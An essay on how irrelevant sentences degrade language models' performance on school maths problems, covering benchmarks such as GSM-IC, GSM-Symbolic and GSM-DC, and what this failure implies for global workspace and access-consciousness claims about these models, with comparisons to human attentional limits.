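# Distractor interference in language models as evidence about workspace-like access

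## What do access consciousness and the global workspace have to do with distraction?

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. They can solve quite hard problems this way, but they can also fail easy problems they would otherwise get right when someone adds an irrelevant sentence. These failures interest philosophers of mind as well as engineers because they may reveal whether the information in a model is available for general use, as conscious information in a person is.

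In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a language model how much Maria would spend on soap in a year if each bar costs $8 and lasts her two months. The model correctly answered $48, the price of six bars. When they added a sentence saying that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every ten months, the model answered $96.

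The model's written working shows roughly where it went wrong. It copied out the fact that a bar lasts two months and the detail about the neighbour, then multiplied $8 by 12, as if Maria needed a new bar every month. Two other prompting methods produced different mistakes. With one, the model applied the ten months from the neighbour's shampoo to Maria's soap and got $960 for the year. With the other, it assumed Maria bought two bars a month and got $192.

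The added sentence is a distractor, meaning input that is irrelevant to the task, and the drop in performance it causes is called interference. The models in that experiment are long out of date, but Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) still found, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, that irrelevant context impaired both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic. The soap case is puzzling because the model was given everything it needed both times, so it is unclear in what sense it had the fact that a bar lasts two months.

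### Access consciousness

The usual vocabulary for this question comes from the philosopher Ned Block. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) defines a state as access-conscious if a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. These conditions are jointly sufficient, but Block does not treat all three as necessary. Speech is the least important because he wants to allow that chimpanzees, which cannot talk, have access-conscious states. Even so, a verbal report is often the best practical guide to whether a state is access-conscious.

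Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain. Block distinguishes it from access consciousness, and the argument from distraction concerns only access.

Access requires more than influence on behaviour. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can reliably guess whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. Information about the line influences their guesses, but they cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted. Block defines access so that such guesses do not count.

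What counts as access consciousness depends largely on what "poised" means. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads it as a kind of disposition, in which a state tends in a certain manner towards the relevant use. Silby, in *On A Distinction Between Access and Phenomenal Consciousness*, stresses that the state must be ready for use, not merely available for it. Access can also come and go. Block compares it to a car that is accessible to its owner now but won't be later, when the owner's wife has taken it.

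The definition concerns what a representation does in a system, not what the system is made of, so it can apply to a machine, and researchers have begun to apply it to language models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its results as arguably evidence for a form of access consciousness in these models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) go further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They report a small, privileged set of internal representations that a model can put into words, hold in mind on request and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Distraction threatens claims like these.

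### The global workspace

Block's definition leaves open what kind of machinery would make a content poised for all these uses. The best-known proposal is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. According to *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020), the theory's central thesis is that contents handled by local processors become conscious only when the brain broadcasts them widely to other processors. Baars meant this as a theory of experience, but Block thought it was really a theory of access, and this report needs it only for that purpose.

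Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long reduce global workspace theory to four conditions: a system must have specialised modules, a bottleneck, global broadcast, and selection that depends on the workspace's current state. Their commentary on the Gurnee paper appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

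Modules are subsystems that work in parallel, each doing a sophisticated job. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2001), who helped develop a version of the theory for the brain, point out that recognising a face or reading a word takes a great deal of computation but can happen without attention, because dedicated circuits handle it. Subtracting 8 from 21 is trivial by comparison, yet it takes conscious effort. Whether a task needs that effort depends on whether the brain already has a connected chain of modules for it.

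The bottleneck arises because the modules together produce far more than the workspace can hold. Stanislas Dehaene's lecture slides at the Collège de France (2026) describe a single coalition of processors reaching the workspace at a time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, illustrate this with binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a different picture in each eye sees the two pictures alternate instead of seeing both at once.

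Global broadcast means that whatever is in the workspace goes out to all the modules. A person can remember, act on and talk about content that reaches memory, planning and speech at the same time, so such content fits Block's definition of access consciousness. However, his definition does not limit how many contents may be poised for use at once. That limit comes from global workspace theory, and whether access requires it is a separate question.

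Finally, selection depends on what the workspace already holds, which lets it carry a task through several steps. For example, a person working on the soap problem is thinking about how many bars Maria needs in a year, and this helps bring in the fact that a bar lasts two months. That gives six bars, which brings in the price. The same dependence lets a distractor interfere. If the neighbour's ten months enters the workspace at the wrong point, it will influence what enters next.

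### How a transformer processes text

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They take in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Even the models that Shi and colleagues tested had windows of several thousand tokens, and the soap problem takes up well under a hundred, so the distractor did not interfere by pushing other information out of the input.

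At each token's position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one reads from this stream and adds something to it. Gurnee and colleagues explain that at the first layer, the stream encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, the model's prediction of the next token can be read directly from the stream. In the layers between, the stream holds whatever the model computes about the text.

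Transformer attention moves information from one position to another. At each position, a component called an attention head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted blend of their contents to the stream. In the standard design, these weights sum to one. Each layer has many heads running in parallel.

"Attention" means different things in psychology and in transformers. In psychology, selective attention favours some contents over others, and Dehaene and Naccache treat it as the gate to consciousness. Transformer attention looks up information, and it happens everywhere in the network at once. Dehaene and colleagues note in their commentary that all past tokens, however far back, are equally accessible to it. Nothing in this design is obviously a narrow gate. Gurnee and colleagues concede that a transformer has no clearly separate input processors and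 that any broadcasting happens within a single forward pass through the layers, whereas the brain relies on recurrent loops. If a language model has a workspace, training must have produced it, because nobody designed one into the model.

A transformer produces one token per pass, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Writing out a chain of thought before the answer helps because later steps can use the results of earlier ones. But a distractor copied into the reasoning also becomes part of the input a second time. Shi and colleagues observe that its presence there can be enough to spoil an answer even when the model never calculates with the irrelevant number, as in their example of the $96 answer.

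### The argument from distraction

Failures like this could suggest that the model never properly had the facts. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar conclusion about reasoning, using a problem about kiwis. Oliver picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The paper takes such errors as a sign that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The argument about access similarly infers a missing capacity from failure under distraction.

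1. The relevant facts are in the model's input.
2. An irrelevant addition stops the model from using those facts correctly.
3. If the facts had been globally available to the model, it would have used them.
4. So the facts were not globally available.

Premise 1 holds by construction, because Shi and colleagues kept every sentence of the original problem, added one, and checked by hand that the right answer stayed the same. Premise 2 rests on comparing how the same model does on the two versions, which differ only in the added sentence.

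Premise 3 is the main philosophical claim, and it is somewhat intuitive. If a fact is ready to serve as a premise, one would expect the system to use it when a question calls for it. If the system doesn't, the obvious explanation is that the fact wasn't ready after all. People reason this way about blindsight. Block discusses the report that a thirsty blindsight patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field (allowing it some poetic licence, since these patients probably cannot make out a glass). People conclude that the patient has no access to the glass.

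The reply is that premise 3 is false of any workspace with limited capacity. In such a workspace, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, contents compete to enter and then to stay. A fact might reach every module while the system is reading the problem, but other content might displace it before the system needs it for the calculation. A system whose workspace functions properly will therefore sometimes fail to use information that was available to it, and competing content makes this more likely. On this view, the answer of $96 is not evidence against a workspace, and may even be the sort of error a workspace theorist should expect.

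A defender of the argument could narrow "globally available" to mean available at the moment of need. This makes premise 3 much easier to defend, but it weakens the conclusion to the claim that the model lacked access to one fact at one moment. That claim is already consistent with Block's remark about the car, and it falls far short of showing that a model has no access-conscious states.

### Missing availability and lost competition

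So the dispute comes down to why a fact went unused, and there are two quite different stories to tell.

Availability is missing when a system holds information, or has it in its input, but its general reasoning could not draw on it even with nothing competing. In humans, the brainstem constantly regulates blood pressure, but people need a cuff to find out what it is. Dehaene and Naccache suggest this regulation as an example of processing that no introspective effort could make conscious, because the circuits involved are not connected through the workspace.

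The other is lost competition, in which the system could have used the information but other content displaced it on this occasion. Block describes a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been running outside the window for some time. Block uses the example to argue that one can experience a noise before having access to it, but it illustrates displacement equally well. The person's hearing and the route from hearing to thought were working, but the conversation had taken up the available capacity. Workspace theorists call such content preconscious, meaning that it is strong enough to enter the workspace but has not been selected for it.

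The cases differ when the competitor goes away. Once the conversation lapses, the person can hear the drill, think about it and complain about it, but the silence doesn't make them aware of their blood pressure.

By that test, the soap problem looks like lost competition, since the model got the plain version right. A defender of the argument could reply that the $48 may have come from a narrow routine that pairs familiar-looking problems with familiar-looking sums, and that the two months may never have become available to anything outside that routine. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect something close to this. Success on the plain version would then show only that the information could steer one kind of response, much as a blindsight patient's correct guess does.

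It is plausible that a model could hold information that some of its processes cannot use. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) assembles evidence that models contain information about their own errors, and sometimes act on it, without that information reaching their judgments about whether their conclusions are justified. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an agent chose a blocked direction in three test cases, but when asked separately, the model correctly reported each time that the way was blocked. Those reports came from a separate run, so they may have recovered information that played no part in the original choice.

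The kiwi answer is awkward for both. The model used 44, 58 and 88, which are all the numbers the sum requires, but it also subtracted an irrelevant five. That error may have nothing to do with limited capacity.

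## How badly do irrelevant sentences disrupt language models?

The soap and kiwi problems show that an irrelevant sentence can mislead a language model, but not how often this happens. Since 2023, researchers have measured this by adding irrelevant material to large sets of school maths problems and comparing accuracy with and without it. In early tests, accuracy fell a lot. In a March 2026 test, leading models lost almost no accuracy when the added material was clearly irrelevant, but still lost a lot when a careful reader might think it mattered.

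Most of these experiments start from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school problems that take a few steps of basic arithmetic.

### One added sentence

The soap problem comes from GSM-IC, a benchmark Shi and colleagues built in 2023. They took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence just before the question.

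They wrote these sentences from templates so that they could vary the topic, the person and the number. For example, one problem asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for some fairground rides. The added sentence might be close to the topic, saying that someone rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day, or off topic, giving someone's shoe size. The person could be Jeanne's neighbour or a stranger called Ada. The number could be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem, or far outside that range. The full set has 58,052 problems, and they tested models on a sample of 4,000.

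The main model tested was OpenAI's code-davinci-002. When it wrote out a chain of thought after seeing one worked example, it solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the same problems with an irrelevant sentence added. When it wrote a short program instead, its accuracy fell from 83% to 54.4%. The most robust method was least-to-most prompting, in which the model first breaks the problem into smaller questions, but accuracy still fell from 94% to 77.5%.

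Shi and colleagues also report that, unless the model had extra help, no method solved more than 18% of the original problems with every sentence they added. The average accuracies are a better guide to how badly the sentences disrupt models, because this test is very strict. The sample contains about 40 versions of each problem on average, and a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would get all 40 right only 13% of the time.

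Even the averages may exaggerate the effect somewhat. The test used only problems that the models had already solved, so even a harmless change of wording might have caused a few failures. But this cannot explain why some added sentences did more damage than others, since they all went into the same problems. Sentences closer to the original problem interfered more. With chain of thought, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem (68.3% against 76.6%). The size of the number in the sentence mattered less (70.2% against 74.6%).

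Simple changes to the prompt recovered some of the lost accuracy. When Shi and colleagues began the prompt with "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions," accuracy with chain of thought rose from 72.4% to 77.8%. A worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence helped about as much, raising accuracy to 76.8%. Merely telling the model to solve grade-school problems made no significant difference.

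Self-consistency recovered more of the lost accuracy. In this method, the model answers the same problem 20 times, with some randomness, and its most common answer is used. This raised accuracy to 88.1% with chain of thought and 93.4% with least-to-most prompting, compared with 96% and 99% for the same methods on the original problems. With either prompting method, at least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the altered problems. A single right answer in 20 could be luck, but luck is much less likely to make the right answer the most common one. So the distractor usually made the right solution less frequent without ruling it out. This fits lost competition more naturally than missing availability, although a narrow routine that works most of the time could produce the same pattern.

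The next generation of models was not obviously better. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) tested models on problems with and without irrelevant numbers. On the simpler problems, adding these numbers lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 93.8% to 65.6% and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 93.8% to 57.4%. Oddly, both models lost less on the more complex problems, where Gemini's score fell from 91.7% to 84.4%.

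### Changing a problem and adding to it

The GSM-Symbolic paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, the source of the kiwi problem, contains two different tests, only one of which concerns distraction.

The paper's main benchmark turns 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generates 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. These versions keep the same reasoning and add no irrelevant information. Changing only the names left most models near their original scores, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. Lower scores on these versions may mean that models memorised the originals or struggle with the new arithmetic, but they aren't evidence of distraction.

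The distraction test, GSM-NoOp, starts from the same templates and adds a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer, like the one about the smaller kiwis. Another set in the paper, GSM-P2, adds two clauses that do affect the answer, such as a discount on phone bills over $10. GSM-P2 is a useful comparison because its problems are longer and also require more work. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the 25 models solved.

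| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses that matter | One clause that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems barely affected GPT-4o's score, but adding one irrelevant clause (NoOp) lowered it by 32 points. Adding two clauses that required extra calculation lowered it by only 7 points. OpenAI's o1-preview did not lose any points on the extra calculation but still lost 15 on NoOp. Added length or difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the NoOp drop.

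Worked examples helped much less than they had in GSM-IC. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same question without the useless clause, so only the numbers and the clause were new in the test question. Accuracy hardly changed for the models they highlight, though some weaker models improved a lot. When they used examples whose solutions ignored a useless clause, Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

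Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. As evidence, they cite the models' tendency to turn statements into calculations, such as treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication. In one problem, the task is to calculate how much Liam should pay for school supplies now, and the statement that prices were 10% lower last year is irrelevant. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90. The researchers suspect that the training problems contained only necessary information, so the models had little practice at ignoring anything.

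This plausibly explains the mistake, but it doesn't show that the models cannot reason. o1-preview still solved more than three quarters of the NoOp problems, and a habit of using every number could explain many of its failures. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems, and few people would conclude from this that those children and adults cannot reason.

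Some adults aren't misled by these changes. *GSM-Plus* (2024) tested three people who had passed a qualifying exam on 50 GSM8K problems and 400 altered versions. They solved 96.8% of the originals and 98.8% of the altered versions, while GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.6%. The altered versions cover eight types of change, so these results don't isolate the effect of distraction.

### The statistical criticisms

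Critics have mostly attacked the template results. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) that a score on 100 questions is very noisy. If Phi-3.5-mini gets 88 of them right, its underlying accuracy could plausibly be between about 80% and 93%, so its average of 82.1% on the new versions of the questions is not clear evidence of a decline.

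They also noticed that the new versions use larger numbers. In one GSM8K question a child has 62 toys, but the template picks a total between 100 and 500, so it could never generate the original. For that template, they estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the larger numbers and 86.6% of the time with more suitable ones. The 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama3-8B, though, the difference was under a point.

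Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that their critics misunderstood reasoning by treating each answer as a weighted coin toss, because someone who really understands a question will get it right every time, whatever names it contains. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

In a larger reanalysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models using a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change, and the larger numbers could account for four of them. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and none was recent, so the reanalysis provides little evidence about the strongest systems. Still, the template results now look like weak evidence that models cannot reason.

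None of this weakens the NoOp result much, and Długosz and colleagues explicitly leave NoOp aside. NoOp uses the same templates as the benchmark it should be compared with, so both have the larger numbers. GPT-4o's drop of 32 points is also far too big to be sampling noise, and it doesn't look like ordinary sensitivity to wording. When *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded maths problems without adding distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing and Claude Opus lost about 3 points.

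### Wrong paths and wrong sums

A model that gives a wrong final answer may have used an irrelevant quantity, or it may have chosen the right quantities and miscalculated. To tell these errors apart, Yang, Huang and colleagues built a benchmark called GSM-DC, in which a program generates each problem from a graph. The nodes are quantities, and the links show which quantities depend on which. Because the graph specifies which quantities the answer requires, the program can add irrelevant ones without changing the solution.

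One example asks how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The problem also includes two distractors, the number of T&T Supermarkets on another campus and a rule for calculating how many seafood supermarkets the Arts Campus has. The seafood rule refers to quantities the model needs, so it is a much closer distractor than an unrelated fact such as someone's shoe size.

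The benchmark scores the written solution as well as the answer. Path accuracy requires the solution to include every quantity it needs and no others. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct. The team gave six models problems with 1 to 15 distractors, along with worked examples and a note setting out the relevant dependencies.

Every model got worse as the number of distractors rose. On problems that take five steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy on the final answer also fell but stayed relatively high. A solution fails on path accuracy if it includes a calculation of an irrelevant quantity, even if the result is never used. The final answers are also easier to guess than usual because the benchmark does its arithmetic modulo 5, which leaves only five possible answers.

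Yang, Huang and colleagues describe the growth in errors with a rough power law:

E ∝ m^δ

Here E is the error rate, m is the number of distractors, and δ measures how steeply E rises with m. The estimated δ for Grok-3-Beta is about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. At these values, doubling the number of distractors would multiply the error rate by about 1.08 on two-step problems and 1.4 on five-step ones.

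The second estimate is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracies. Grok-3-Beta's errors on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. Starting from 57%, an exponent of 0.49 would push the error rate above 100% by the fourth distractor. Perhaps the fit used another measure of error or only part of the range. More distractors clearly cause more errors, but the exact shape of the curve is too uncertain to support much theory.

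The most useful figures on path errors and calculation errors come from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that the team trained themselves. After training on problems without distractors, it got every step right in 82% of test problems without distractors but only 36% of those with them. In 59% of the problems with distractors, it strayed from the correct solution path, and in another 5% it followed the path but made a calculation error. Distractors do harm arithmetic, as the paper emphasises, but they cause far more errors by leading the model to choose the wrong quantities.

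Training the same model on problems full of distractors almost removed the effect on problems of up to 15 steps, the longest in its training data. Its step accuracy on these was 78% with distractors and 82% without. On longer problems, its accuracy was only about 19% with distractors and 20% without, so distractors had little room to lower it.

### Making distractors harder

Some distractors in earlier benchmarks are easy to dismiss. For example, one problem asks how many cats remain in a pet shop after a sale and mentions the humidity. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, tried to create more tempting distractors by having a language model write them and then criticise them.

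GPT-3.5-turbo adds an irrelevant condition to a GSM8K problem. Further prompts check that the condition introduces a new quantity, makes the problem harder and fits the story. The condition must also not include a phrase that reveals it is irrelevant, such as "but he doesn't buy any". If the condition fails a check, the model receives an explanation and tries again.

In one of the resulting problems, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each, and the added condition is that a medium pizza has 12 slices. In a subtler problem, which the team used as an example for the generator, five friends share a restaurant bill, with a $5 service fee if the total is more than $26. The total is $25, so the fee is irrelevant, but a solver has to work out the bill to know this.

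Llama2-7B solved 62% of the original problems, about 56% of those in each of two earlier GSM8K variants, and only 40% of those in the new set. This suggests that how much a distractor lowers accuracy depends heavily on how well it fits the problem, as the GSM-IC results had already indicated.

But the comparison uses only one small model, and the checks are not very reliable. The method relies on GPT-3.5-turbo to check that the added condition leaves the answer unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, the checking model flags a three-digit serial number that doesn't appear in the problem. Some of the 22-point drop may therefore come from problems whose correct answer changed.

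### What remains in 2026

The same doubt applies to NoOp, because Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues did the work, never released the questions. Not all of the few examples in the paper are clear-cut. One asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins, and adds that the buyers plan to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, which is wrong, though the question's wording somewhat encourages that mistake.

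*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new distractor clauses in the style of the published examples, which gave 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and accepted only 117 of them. In one accepted clause, four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets were later reclassified from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could change the score.

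The rerun covered GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The drop on the unfiltered problems was almost the same as in the original paper. On the 117 filtered problems, it was between 0 and 2 percentage points, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero for any of the models.

The GPT-4o rerun used a version from August 2024, when Mirzadeh and colleagues were doing their work. The model can't have improved in the meantime, so the difference in results must come from the clauses. Most of GPT-4o's original 32-point drop may have come from clauses that a reasonable reader could take into account. It would be wrong to conclude that models were once distracted by NoOp and no longer are.

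The filtering may have been too strict, however. GPT-5.5 also rejected a clause saying that some items were on sale for €12 each last month, though most people would easily ignore last month's price when asked about today's. A language model might well reject fair clauses because language models find them confusing. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, but the drop was still indistinguishable from zero with the clauses it kept. Also, 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

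A better test would use clauses that people have checked and compare them with neutral filler of the same length containing the same numbers. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) built a set like this, but used it to study the internal workings of older open models such as Llama-3.3-70B.

The best current estimate is that adding one plainly irrelevant clause to a school maths problem lowers a leading model's score by at most a couple of points. This is a problem for the argument from distraction, whose second premise is that irrelevant additions stop models from using the facts correctly. The strongest models now show few such failures on these problems.

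Distractors still sharply reduce smaller models' accuracy, at least in some languages. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to maths problems in Bangla. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen 2.5 (3B) fell from 53.7% to 13% on one set. Models trained to reason at length did much better, but still lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much text per problem. The most damaging distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the question, much as in GSM-IC three years earlier.

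Word problems are also an unusually mild setting, with a few short sentences and a single question. Researchers have found or looked for interference in noisier settings, including misleading context in *Lost in the Noise* (2026) and extra documents and side tasks in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026). These settings bear more directly on whether anything inside a model gets overloaded.

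## What interference does a limited-capacity workspace predict?

A workspace with limited capacity will sometimes lose information that the system could have used. This prediction is so loose that it fits almost any failure, including cases where the system never had the information in a usable form. Testing the idea requires more specific predictions about which tasks should interfere with each other, what the losses should look like, and what should reverse them. Psychologists have spent decades working these out for people, mostly by giving them two tasks at once.

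### How one content shuts out another

*Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) proposes that a content enters the workspace through a feedback loop. Neurons that represent a word, for example, send signals to workspace neurons, which send amplifying signals back. If the original activity is strong enough and lasts long enough, the loop sustains itself. Weaker or briefer activity may still pass through many specialised circuits, but it soon dies away.

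Mashour and colleagues call the sudden start of this loop ignition. The workspace neurons that code for the current content become active, while inhibition suppresses the rest. About 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, people's brain activity starts to differ between trials where they see it and trials where they miss it.

The theory expects interference because, while one content occupies the workspace, inhibition stops others from starting their own loops, so a second content has to wait or disappears. Because the loop reinforces itself, a content should get in either fully or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache describe selection as a spontaneous process, constrained by the person's goals, context and rewards. No overseer chooses the content, and these constraints don't guarantee that the relevant one gets in.

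### Accessible but not accessed

A content that loses the competition for the workspace may still be processed unconsciously. In *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) classify unconscious processing by what keeps a content out of the workspace.

A subliminal stimulus is too weak or too brief to start the loop, even when a person attends to it. Experimenters usually produce one by masking, in which they flash a word and immediately cover it with another pattern. Attention can still help the brain process such a stimulus. A blindsight patient known as GY responded faster and more accurately to targets in his blind field when a visible arrow pointed to them, but he still said he could not see the targets.

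A preconscious stimulus, like the unnoticed drill, fails to enter the workspace only because the workspace is occupied or attention is elsewhere. The brain holds the stimulus in a sensory buffer for a few hundred milliseconds, and it can still enter late if the workspace becomes free in that time and nothing else has erased the buffer. The term comes from Freud, who used it for unconscious material that can easily become conscious.

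Long before anyone tested language models with distractors, workspace theorists had a category for information that is accessible but not accessed, so they did not invent it to explain away failures on those tests.

Dehaene and colleagues also give three reasons why some information can never enter the workspace. First, the nervous system may store it only in the strengths of connections between neurons, which would explain why people can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing how they tell. Second, the information may be spread across many neurons, with no small group that signals it clearly. For example, cells early in the visual system jointly encode everything in a scene, including any faces, but a person sees the faces only if later areas extract them. Third, the neurons that carry the information may lack two-way links to the workspace, as with blood pressure.

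| Kind of information | What keeps it out of the workspace | Would removing a competitor let it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | It exists only in connection strengths | No |
| Not explicit | No small group of neurons signals it clearly | No |
| Disconnected | Its neurons lack two-way links to the workspace | No |
| Subliminal | Its activity is too weak or too brief | No |
| Preconscious | The workspace is occupied, or attention is elsewhere | Yes, while the buffer lasts |

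The last column separates missing availability from lost competition. By that test, a subliminal stimulus is a case of missing availability, even though a stronger version of it would enter the workspace. A borderline case is a fact that a system registers just strongly enough to enter on its own. It might fail to enter when a distractor adds noise, even if the two don't compete for capacity.

Brain imaging gives some support to the distinction between subliminal and preconscious processing. When people attend elsewhere, removing the mask from a stimulus changes only early activity in visual areas. When the stimulus is strong and whether people see it depends on attention, the difference in brain activity between seen and unseen stimuli comes later and involves frontal and parietal areas.

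The preconscious category is controversial because the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, like Block, suspects that people experience preconscious contents without having access to them. But both sides agree that people don't have access to them.

### What people miss when they are busy

In inattentional blindness, the psychological refractory period and the attentional blink, people miss information they could easily have used, or are slow to use it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, attribute the first two effects to a bottleneck that handles one representation at a time. Workspace theorists explain the attentional blink in the same way.

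In the attentional blink, people miss something that appears soon after something else they have noticed. Jane Raymond, Kimron Shapiro and Karen Arnell (1992), in *Temporary suppression of visual processing in an RSVP task*, showed people a rapid stream of black letters and asked them to name the one white letter and say whether an X came after it. People often missed an X that appeared between about 180 and 450 milliseconds after the white letter. When told to ignore the white letter, they detected the X well. The X was therefore visible enough to detect, and people missed it because they also had to identify the white letter.

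Dehaene and colleagues describe a later version that used words and recorded brain activity. For about the first 180 milliseconds, the brain's response to a word that participants missed was large and almost identical to its response to a word they saw. But participants gave the missed words the lowest visibility rating, the same rating they gave when there was no word.

The psychological refractory period is a delay. A person hears a tone and presses a key to show whether it was high or low, then sees a letter and names it. If the letter comes soon after the tone, the person names it late. A bottleneck makes a precise prediction about how late. Suppose that the decision about the tone keeps the bottleneck busy until time T, the letter appears at time s, and it takes time p to perceive the letter. The letter then has to wait for:

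wait = T − (s + p), or zero if that is negative

If T is 300 milliseconds and p is 100, a letter that appears at 50 milliseconds waits 150, one that appears at 150 waits 50, and one that appears at 200 or later does not wait. Moving the two stimuli 100 milliseconds closer together therefore delays the second response by 100 milliseconds, as long as the second task still has to wait for the first. Harold Pashler's *Dual-task interference in simple tasks* (1994) reviews many experiments that come close to this pattern. Mashour and colleagues cite experiments in which a second task delayed conscious perception itself by much more than 300 milliseconds.

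Inattentional blindness lasts longer than either of these effects. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock gave people a demanding visual task and then, on a single trial, showed something unexpected elsewhere on the screen, typically for 200 milliseconds. Many people denied that anything had been there. In some conditions, they missed a large black circle shown at the centre of their gaze for 700 milliseconds. People who missed a word were still more likely to use it when asked to complete a word from its first letters.

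In *Gorillas in our midst*, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999) asked 192 people to watch a video and count the passes made by one of two basketball teams. During the game, either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players, and only 54% of the viewers noticed. The share was 64% among those who kept a single count of passes and 45% among those who kept separate counts of bounced and aerial passes.

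A limited-capacity workspace can keep irrelevant material out or let it in, depending on how well the system selects what enters. The viewers who missed the gorilla kept it out and went on counting, so they weren't distracted in the sense that matters for language models. The soap problem does show that kind of distraction, because the irrelevant material got in.

### Irrelevant information in people

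Studies of working memory, which keeps a few items in mind for current use, suggest that people differ a lot in how well they select what enters it. In *Neural measures reveal individual differences in controlling access to working memory* (2005), Edward Vogel, Andrew McCollough and Maro Machizawa asked people to remember the orientations of red bars and ignore blue ones. They measured an electrical signal on the scalp that grows with the number of items a person holds in mind.

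In people with high working-memory capacity, the signal for two red bars and two blue ones looked much like the signal for two red bars alone. In people with low capacity, it looked more like the signal for four red bars, because they were also storing the blue bars they were trying to ignore.

People with low capacity seem to have filled some of their room with irrelevant items. Their distractibility may therefore come more from poor filtering than from a smaller store, although poor filtering does harm only if room is limited.

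Working memory also differs from the workspace. Baars and McGovern (1996) write in *Cognitive views of consciousness* that people can typically hold three or four items in working memory without rehearsal. Mashour and colleagues propose that only the item in the focus of attention is conscious, and that the others stay unconscious until the person brings them back. So the bar experiment is indirect evidence about the workspace.

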